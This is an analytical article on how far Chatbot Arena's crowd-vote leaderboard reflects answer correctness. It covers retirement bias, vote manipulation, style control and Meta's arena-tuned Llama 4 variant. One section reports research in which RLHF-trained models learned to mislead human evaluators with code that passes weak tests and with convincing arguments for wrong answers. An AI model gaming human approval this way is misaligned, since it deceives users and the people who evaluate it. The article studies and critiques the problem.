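Arena's published code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, often without announcement. This had happened to 89 percent of fully open-source models, 87.8 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of proprietary ones.

Removing a model can distort the remaining models' scores because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues had model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task and only 20 percent on another, then gradually shifted the prompts from the first task to the second. When D was removed halfway through, B avoided the later losses that would have offset its early wins, so it finished higher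 than it should have. The simulation does not measure how large this error was on the real leaderboard.

Arena's reweighting, in use since July 2025, corrects for how often two models were matched, but it cannot show how a model retired in 2024 would have answered 2026 prompts. Arena still counts battles against retired models when scoring current ones, because they make those scores more precise.

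### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw an unreleased model |
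| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers may test as many as the system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded, or both worse and more expensive than others |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Public models are usually equally likely to appear, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

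The list of retired models dates from June 2025. Arena's adjustments to how often models appear have also become harder to follow. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentioned showing new or leading models more often, but the October version gives no examples of adjustments.

Arena now marks a score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. Under a rule it proposed in 2025, the label would have applied only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would have stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes. If a model joins the leaderboard before its official release, its developer must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which helps guard against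 another dispute like the one over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Arena seems to have weakened its commitment to publishing its votes. In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data". Outsiders can run Arena's ranking code on that fraction, but they can't check the published ranking against every vote.

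### How few votes can change a rank

Voters can distort a ranking even if the operator treats every model alike. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10 percent of votes came from people who did not care or wanted to promote a particular model, some models could move by up to five places.

If 10 percent of voters are indifferent and choose at random, a model that would have won 60 percent of its battles wins 59 percent, and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. When random votes are spread evenly over all the models, they narrow every gap this way, so they mainly disturb the order of models that were already close. If dishonest votes for one model make up 10 percent of the votes in its battles with equal opponents, they raise its score by about 35 points.

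Arena also found two biases in the battles it started from direct chats in 2026. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model they were already talking to. The second bias could help companies with popular chatbots, since more of these battles would begin in conversations with their models. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate the average advantage and remove it from the scores.

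Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that removing a few votes could change the top of a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the analysis to seven datasets. Removing five particular votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models was enough to change the leader. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 votes by people recruited for their expertise, changing the leader took the removal of 92 votes, or 2.74 percent.

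The gap between first and second place is a more likely explanation for this contrast than the voters' expertise. MT-Bench compares only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the others. The other datasets don't support the idea that expert votes produce more stable rankings. In an arena for web development, where the voters were also a crowd, changing the leader required removing 1.7 percent of the votes. In a dataset of professional basketball games, which involve no voters, removing 24 of 109,892 results was enough.

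In the Chatbot Arena data, the average model had about 1,800 votes. For two such models, removing one of the leader's wins over the runner-up narrows the gap by roughly 0.4 points, so five removals close a gap of about 2 points. The margin of error on each score would be around 16 points, so the votes had never established which model was better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move ahead by more than the confidence intervals allowed. Meeting this test required 13 times as many changes on average, but some rankings still flipped before 5 percent of the data had changed. Random changes had little effect.

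The same research shows that a small number of chosen votes could promote or demote a particular model. Arena tries to prevent this by screening for bots and suspicious voters and limiting how often people can vote. Its filter for conversations that could reveal a model's identity caught less than 4 percent of all votes in July 2025.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena ranks models by what people prefer and also sells developers information that can help their models win more votes. It launched this paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025, and its clients include companies at the top of its public rankings. In January 2026, Arena said it was working with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that AI developers used its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences".

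LMArena's business has grown quickly. The company reported that its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 million in December 2025. In June 2026, Angelopoulos put it at more than $100 million. Investors valued the company at $600 million in May 2025, according to unnamed sources cited in PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). The valuation reached $1.7 billion in January 2026 and, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News, $3.1 billion that October.

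In its defense, the company says that AI developers need neutral evaluation. When it raised its first funding in 2025, LMArena promised to always remain "neutral, open, community-driven", and Angelopoulos has since described the platform as free and independent. The scoring formula does not include payments, and the public casts the votes. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted.

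Arena's staff decide how often models appear, which votes to discard and when to retire a model, and each decision can affect a customer's ranking. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so their audit cannot show whether customers have received better treatment since. Outsiders would need the complete record of votes, pairings and private tests to find out.

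## Working out what a vote measures when the voter cannot check the answer

Even a complete record of every vote and pairing would not establish what the votes measure. How well a ranking reflects correctness depends on how often voters can tell which answer is right, and on which answers they tend to prefer when they can't.

### The checkable share

Suppose that model A is more accurate than model B, but B writes more pleasing answers. Let v be the checkable share, the fraction of battles in which the voter can tell which answer is more correct. A wins 60 percent of these battles. It doesn't win them all, because B is sometimes the one that gets the question right. In the remaining battles voters follow other cues, and A wins only 44 percent to B's 56. Ignoring ties, A's share of all votes is

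A's share = 0.60 × v + 0.44 × (1 − v) = 0.44 + 0.16 × v

A leads only if its share is above one half, so v has to exceed 0.06/0.16, or 37.5 percent.

| Battles the voter can check | A's share of votes | A's lead in Arena score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 44.0% | −42 |
| 20% | 47.2% | −19 |
| 37.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 52.0% | +14 |
| 80% | 56.8% | +48 |
| 100% | 60.0% | +70 |

The rows compare the same two models and differ only in the voters' ability to check the answers. If voters can check 20 percent of battles, B, the less accurate model, leads by 19 points. With 40,000 votes between the two models, the 95 percent interval would be about 3 points either way, so B would be clearly ahead.

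The threshold depends on two margins. If a is A's margin over an even split in checkable battles and b is B's margin in the others, A leads when v is greater than b/(a + b). In the example, a is 0.10 and b is 0.06. If B's answers were only slightly more pleasing, with b at 0.02, A would lead once voters could check about 17 percent of battles. If A were only slightly more accurate, with a at 0.03, A would lead only if voters could check more than two thirds of them. A leaderboard could therefore rank strong models above much less accurate ones and still misorder models of similar accuracy.

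If model A is both more accurate and more pleasing, it leads regardless of the share of battles in which voters can check the answers. The order can reverse only when one model is more accurate and the other is more pleasing. The calculation also simplifies how people vote by treating each battle as either checkable or not. A voter may partly recognize an error, or notice it and forgive it because the rest of the answer is useful.

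### Guessing and being misled

B leads in the example only because it wins 56 percent of the battles that voters cannot check. If voters chose at random in those battles, A would win half of them, and its overall share of votes would be 0.5 + 0.1 × v, where v is the share of battles that voters can check. A would therefore lead whenever v is above zero. If voters could check 20 percent of battles, A would win 52 percent of votes and lead by 14 rating points, compared with 70 if they could check every battle.

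Guessing therefore increases the number of votes needed to rank models but does not change their order. Distinguishing a 52 percent share from an even split takes about 2,400 decisive votes, while a 60 percent share takes about 100. An arena with millions of votes often has enough.

More votes do not correct a consistent lean toward the wrong answer. People who trust large crowds often have Condorcet's jury theorem in mind. If 1,001 people independently judge the same question and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. But if each has a 45 percent chance, the majority is wrong equally often.

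An arena also averages votes differently from a jury. Most battles have a new prompt and a single voter, so there is usually no majority to correct a mistaken vote. Instead, the rating model averages across battles when it computes a score. A mistaken vote for model B on a tax question can cancel a mistaken vote for model A on a question about medicines, if mistakes are as likely to help one model as the other.

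Voters' tastes can also cancel, even if they are not random. Suppose B writes long answers, and people who like long answers choose B 70 percent of the time, while people who like short ones choose it 30 percent of the time. If the two groups are the same size, B wins half of these battles. If 70 percent of voters like long answers, B wins 58 percent. Averaging over many people helps when their errors are independent or balanced, but not when most of them make the same error. Only experiments can show which case applies to chatbot voters.

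### Four ways to check an answer

A voter can catch a wrong answer by already knowing the right one, running the code, opening a cited source or noticing a contradiction, but all of these work better on easy questions.

Voters can probably check an answer most reliably when they already know it, as visitors often do when they test a chatbot with questions from their own field. But people who ask because they need the answer usually don't know it. Fewer people know the answer as questions become more specialized, so the share of answers that voters can check is likely to be lowest for the questions that are hardest for models.

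Even when people can run the code, a program can pass the tests they think of and still be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a small language model for programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard technique that trains a model toward answers people approve of. The approval usually comes from an automatic scorer that imitates people's judgments. In a pilot study, people judged a program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

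Ten students with experience in Python then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6 percent of incorrect programs from the original model and 47.9 percent from the trained one. Some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. The trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests even more. They spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

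Training the model also made contradictions harder to find. In a second task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They also saw the model's argument for one of the answers. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often had visible flaws, such as supporting one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing.

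Wen and colleagues trained two versions of this model, one of which was rewarded by a scorer based on people's judgments of similar arguments. With that version, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong only half the time, so the evaluators were being misled. The error rate rose for 71 percent of them, which suggests that most people were swayed in the same direction.

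The other version got its reward from a scorer based on Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators approved 46.7 percent of its wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent afterward, although its accuracy barely changed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that serious bugs made the training unrealistic. The training software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. It is not surprising that the model learned to be persuasive when it could not learn to be right. When they corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes for training and switched to a newer base model, training appeared to make the model much more accurate and not more misleading. They did not rerun the other two experiments. In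 the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training makes models this deceptive. It weakens the evidence about the evaluators less, because they did approve well-argued wrong answers. A model that cannot work out the answer but is rewarded for winning approval is also in much the same position as a chatbot asked a question beyond its knowledge.

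### Links that nobody opens

A cited source should let voters check claims outside their own knowledge. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voters use citations this way, collecting more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 in a separate arena for models that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations.

The researchers then took about 800 conversations and used a language model to judge whether each cited web page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each was related to the vote. The estimates for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

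The most likely explanation is that most voters noticed the links but did not open them. However, the analysis shows only a correlation, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough. The language model may also have mislabeled some pages. Voters did react to where a link led. They were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media, and somewhat less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events, so the preference for other sources may have been sensible.

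*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found a similar habit in evaluators who scored chatbot answers over three rounds. They took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Simplifying the task did not stop them from disagreeing with one another, but they shared this shortcut, and averaging cannot remove an error that evaluators share.

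An arena shows two answers side by side, which gives voters a check that most of these studies lacked. If one answer gives a maximum dose of two tablets and the other four, the voter learns that at least one is probably wrong and may look up the dose. But the voter still can't tell from the disagreement which answer is wrong, and gets no warning when both models make the same mistake.

### How confidence hides errors

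A voter who cannot check a claim may judge it by how confidently it is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this by giving several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They paid crowd workers to mark the errors in each answer, told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and then checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

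| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the authors found the most. The authors checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences between their three figures could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing, and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large to be explained by a small sample. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the authors found fewer errors in them.

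In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to mark errors in 900 answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The first group showed that ordinary people could find these errors when asked to look, so the raters either did not look or did not mind very much. Voters in a battle may therefore choose on other grounds even when they could check the answers.

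People may also extend trust from one answer to the next. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) compared language models with human advisors. A record of helpful advice made the language models more persuasive but did not do the same for the humans. True claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when humans made them. Participants also rated the language models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable overall.

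An arena hides the models' names, so a model's reputation cannot help it at the start of a battle. In a longer chat, though, voters who see a model handle an easy question well may also trust its answer to a harder one. The study did not test this directly, since its participants were taking advice, not choosing between two anonymous answers.

### Comparing crowd votes with expert votes

The best-known evidence in favor of crowd votes comes from the platform's founders. For the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues, LMSYS selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had experts vote on them again, blind. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, not necessarily specialists in the subject of the question, who spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked the answers' claims with a search engine.

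The crowd's votes matched the experts' in 73 to 83 percent of cases, and the two experts matched each other in 79 to 90 percent. These rates are less reassuring than they look because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so two people would often agree even if they had chosen for unrelated reasons. Against Llama 2, the crowd chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2 percent of the time and Expert 1 chose it 89.4 percent of the time. If their votes on individual battles had been unrelated, they would have agreed 74.6 percent of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), and they actually agreed 72.8 percent of the time. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each pair of voters, treating every vote as decisive.

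| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters compared | Actual agreement | Expected if votes were unrelated |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

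The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better overall, which is what a ranking requires. But on individual battles, the crowd agreed with the experts only slightly more often than expected from the win rates alone, and in one case less often. The experts did not always agree with each other much more often than the crowd agreed with them. LMSYS explains that some prompts had no right answer, so either response could reasonably win. It attributes the crowd's lower agreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

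The crowd also saw smaller differences between the models than the two experts did. The crowd's votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 254 points ahead of Llama 2, while the experts' votes put it about 370 and 329 points ahead. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was 203 points with the crowd, and 269 and 370 with the experts. Voters who sometimes guess at random would produce this pattern. But the test could not have detected a consistent preference for well-written wrong answers, because GPT-4 Turbo was probably both the more accurate model and the better writer. A harder test would pair an accurate but plain model with a less accurate but more polished one.

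Miroyan and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with models that search the web. Three expert annotators judged 100 battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voters 68 percent of the time, where random voting would give 50 percent. Agreement was lower than in the 2024 test, but no two of these models were as far apart as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, so fewer battles were easy to judge.

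This figure allows a very rough estimate of the checkable share. If the experts were always right, and voters chose correctly when they could check and guessed otherwise, 68 percent agreement would mean a checkable share of 36 percent. With only 100 battles, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 percent, which includes the 37.5 percent threshold in the earlier example. The true share would be lower if the experts were swayed by the same links and layout as the voters, and it could be higher if the experts misunderstood what the visitor wanted.

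The older experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues used models that were small or weak by today's standards, and their mistakes were presumably easier to spot. Leading models now make fewer obvious mistakes, so spotting the remaining ones is more likely to take specialist knowledge or a long search. Many chatbots now also search the web and supply links, which help voters who open them but can mislead those who only count them. Arena tries to remove the effect of some visible cues from its scores with a statistical correction called style control, but this doesn't help voters work out which answer was right.

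### The case for the crowd

Voters can often recognize correct answers, at least in some subjects. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), Li, Ganti and colleagues studied 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena. They scored the answers on 12 qualities and trained a program to predict the votes from those scores. The strongest predictors included correctness, completeness and plausibility, which they defined as sounding right regardless of truth.

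This is evidence that correctness affects votes, but the case is favorable because many people can check a short calculation, and the leading models in the data (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1) often made visible arithmetic mistakes. AI judges supplied most of the scores, and they may also mistake a plausible answer for a correct one. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, completeness and plausibility predicted the votes better than correctness did. Correct answers also tend to sound plausible, so the effects of correctness and plausibility are hard to separate.

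In a more direct test, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text arena, hiding the citations so voters could not count links. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, with 45 percent ties. On simple factual questions, though, voters preferred the version with search. They may have recognized more accurate or more recent information. They may also have liked the precise figures, dates and names that web search tends to add, which would look just as impressive if they were wrong.

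Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. As evidence they cite Singh and colleagues' audit of private testing and unequal sampling, which did not measure persuasion. The results for mathematics and web search suggest that the conclusion is too broad, because voters respond to correctness when they can see it. It applies better to questions whose answers voters can't check.

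Many requests have no correct answer, so people can prefer different responses without any of them being mistaken. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, four computer science students compared answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. They had clear instructions and unlimited time, and rated each answer separately on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when one model was much stronger than the other.

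On such requests, the person who wrote the prompt may be the best judge available. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only that person knows the intent behind the prompt, so an outside expert can prefer an answer that would not have helped. They classified only 19.3 percent of the prompts in their arena as simple factual lookups, but the rest included explanations, recommendations and analyses, which can also contain factual errors. For example, a laptop recommendation can rest on a false claim about the battery.

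The earlier example counts a battle as uncheckable both when the voter cannot recognize the correct answer and when there is no correct answer. Suppose that half of all battles are matters of taste, and that voters can check 40 percent of the factual ones. The checkable share is then 20 percent, and B leads by 19 points overall. This is the right order for someone who wants help with cover letters, because B wins 56 percent of the battles about taste.

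That order is wrong for someone who wants facts, and a separate leaderboard for factual questions would barely correct it. Model A would win 50.4 percent of the votes there, a lead of less than 3 rating points, compared with 70 if every voter could check the answers. Distinguishing that lead from a tie would take about 60,000 decisive votes between the two models.

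## Correcting for length, formatting and tone

Voters who cannot check an answer can still see how long it is, how it is formatted and how friendly it sounds. An arena can record these features, estimate their effect on votes and remove that effect from the scores. Chatbot Arena introduced such a correction, called style control, in August 2024.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the founders asked why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did so well on their leaderboard, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested they should. They concluded that presentation accounted for part of the difference.

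### Adding style to the rating model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, list items and bold text. Each γ is the effect of one feature on the odds of winning. When the two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the odds depend only on the models' strengths.

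For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a ratio of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalizes the ratios, presumably by dividing them by their standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference for each feature and readers can compare the coefficients.

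The program estimates the effect of length from the votes instead of using a preset value. It finds the model strengths and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate length from strength because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others.

Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and z is simply +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

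| Battles | Number | Won by A | A's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's answer longer | 800 | 440 | 55% |
| B's answer longer | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |

A's 53 percent gives it a raw lead of 21 points. To correct the lead, the fit has to match both win rates. The natural logarithm of the odds is 0.2 for a 55 percent win rate and −0.2 for 45 percent, so

λ_A − λ_B + γ = 0.2

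λ_A − λ_B − γ = −0.2

Adding the two equations shows that λ_A − λ_B is zero, so γ is 0.2 and A's lead disappears. The model with the longer answer won 55 percent of the time, and A was ahead only because its answers were usually longer. If A had won 60 percent of the battles in which its answer was longer and 50 percent of the others, style control would have reduced its lead from 56 points to 35.

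Arena estimates one coefficient per feature from all models' battles. This helps with a model that almost always writes more than its opponents, because few of its own battles include a shorter answer from it for comparison. But it also assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model and every kind of prompt.

### Which features move votes

Length has by far the largest effect. The table shows the coefficients that LMSYS published in 2024 and those from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), which added emojis and tone to the fit. The points are the coefficients converted to the Arena score scale.

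| Feature | 2024 coefficient | In points | 2025 coefficient | In points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 0.238 | 41 |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.020 | 3 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.029 | 5 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.014 | 2 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 | −1 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit longer would win about 56 percent of the time. One extra unit of headings or bold text would hardly change the result. Formatting looks more important when the fit leaves out length. The coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, more than three times its value when length is included, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

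In the 2024 ranking, the correction moved Grok-2 mini from sixth place to eighteenth, GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

For the 2025 analysis, LMArena had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time, which LMArena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and like it when it does.

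These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which models used each tone. LMArena had noticed that recent models were more expressive than older ones, and they are also likely to be better. In the fit, which adjusts for the models' strengths, the tone coefficients range only from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive.

Tone can also coincide with mistakes. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot tells the user there was no need to say Sally was a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. That answer should lose whatever its tone, but if negative answers are wrong more often than others, the estimated effect of tone will include some losses caused by mistakes.

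Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data to AI developers, lists long answers, heavy formatting and emojis as the easiest ways to climb the ranking. LMArena's results support the claim about length but only weakly support the one about formatting. They don't support the claim about emojis, which had a coefficient of about zero even when the fit left out length and formatting. Emojis could still help indirectly if they make an answer seem more cheerful.

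### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta showed most clearly how far a developer could tune a model for the arena. On 5 April, it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

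Meta had not released the experimental version. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reports that researchers found fine print in which Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality". Testers had already noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called the arena result fake and said that failing to release the winning model was a slight to Meta's community. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the preceding month.

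Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had not interpreted the arena's policy as developers were expected to, and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to add the released version to the arena and to update its rules, which The Verge noted had not explicitly forbidden what Meta did. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, tuned for chat, also did well on LMArena. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed their uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running them.

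LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. By 12 April LMArena had ranked the released version thirty-second. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o. Many models had similar scores, so the released version was not as far behind as its rank suggests. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model, ranked below some older Qwen models in the same list.

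Style control accounted for only a small part of the difference. It moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, still 27 places above the released one. Meta may also have improved the experimental version in ways that go beyond presentation, such as keeping up a conversation. Or voters may have liked something that the correction did not measure, perhaps its tone. The experimental Maverick was among the models that lost places when LMArena controlled for style, emojis and sentiment together later that month.

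Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later cited the episode as a reason not to rely on such rankings. In remarks quoted by Willison, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model but was not near the top. Meta had advertised the high score a few weeks earlier, but his account is still useful evidence because he runs the company that did the tuning.

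To address such substitutions, Arena's current rules require written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The developer of a model listed before its release must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and must keep it available for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could have kept its second place only by releasing the experimental version. That would have resolved Simon Willison's complaint to The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that earned it. It would not have made the score a better guide to accuracy, because the rules don't prevent developers from tuning the models they release to win votes.

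### What the correction leaves in, and what it takes out by mistake

Style control can remove only the effects of features that somebody has measured. Its four original features do not include confident tone, number of citations, flattery or technical vocabulary. A confident tone and many citations can both impress voters who don't check the claims.

Developers can also respond to a correction by tuning for cues it doesn't cover, such as warmth. If extra length helps a model as much as it helps the average model, it raises the raw score but not the corrected one, so developers who want a high corrected score have more reason to work on other cues. LMArena introduced sentiment control eight months after style control, and only after it had noticed that models were becoming more expressive, though they may have changed for other reasons.

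Correcting for length can also make the opposite error and remove credit that a model deserved. In the example with 1,000 battles, the winning answers may have been longer because they were padded or because they included a step that the other model had left out. The votes would be the same in both cases, so the correction would wipe out A's lead either way. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024. When a model works through a reasoning question step by step, its answer gets longer and is also more likely to be right, so part of the length coefficient may reflect voters' preference for correct answers.

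An arena could isolate the effect of formatting by showing some voters an answer with headings and others the same answer without them. Length is harder to isolate because shortening an answer usually removes content too. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but LMArena acknowledged that the sentiment analysis the following year still relied on ordinary votes.

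Even a perfect correction would not let voters recognize the right answer. If style control removed everything that made a less accurate model's answers more pleasing, voters who could not check the answers would effectively be guessing. The more accurate model would then lead, but its lead would understate its advantage in accuracy.

### The case for leaving style in

Some of what style control removes is useful to readers. LMSYS itself wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Headings help someone find the relevant step in a long set of instructions, and a person who asks for a detailed explanation has good reason to prefer the longer answer. Someone writing a message of condolence mostly needs help with tone.

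The corrected score estimates how often a model would win if its answers always matched its opponents' in length and formatting. Users seldom encounter that situation, because they get the answer as the model writes it. The raw score is therefore the more direct guide for somebody choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation. The corrected score is more relevant to a company building its own product, because the company can tell a model how long its answers should be and whether to use headings.

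LMSYS conceded that choosing which features count as style was partly a matter of interpretation, and mentioned that the correction could also include words associated with refusals. But a model that refuses reasonable requests is less useful, and correcting for refusals would hide this. Scale AI corrects its rival ranking for loading time as well as length and formatting. That makes sense for comparing the quality of answers, although speed may also matter to users.

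The best argument for the correction is that readers can see both rankings. If a model drops twelve places, as Grok-2 mini did, much of its original position came from length and formatting or from something correlated with them. Readers who know this can look at its answers and decide whether the extra length is useful.

### Where Arena applies it

At first, style control was an optional view. In spring 2025 the main rank was still uncorrected, with the corrected rank in a column beside it, according to a copy of the table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. xAI's Grok-3 ranked first without the correction and third with it.

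The text leaderboard now appears to use style control by default. Arena mentions it in its FAQ when explaining how the ranking works, and has treated the uncorrected model as an exception elsewhere. In August 2025, it announced in its changelog that the web search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how. This suggests that coefficients estimated on one kind of request may not suit another.

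When Arena released its leaderboard history in 2026, it included versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video. Counting headings and bold text would make little sense for a picture, but a website can win votes by looking good even if its code is faulty.

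## Testing whether votes still separate the strongest models

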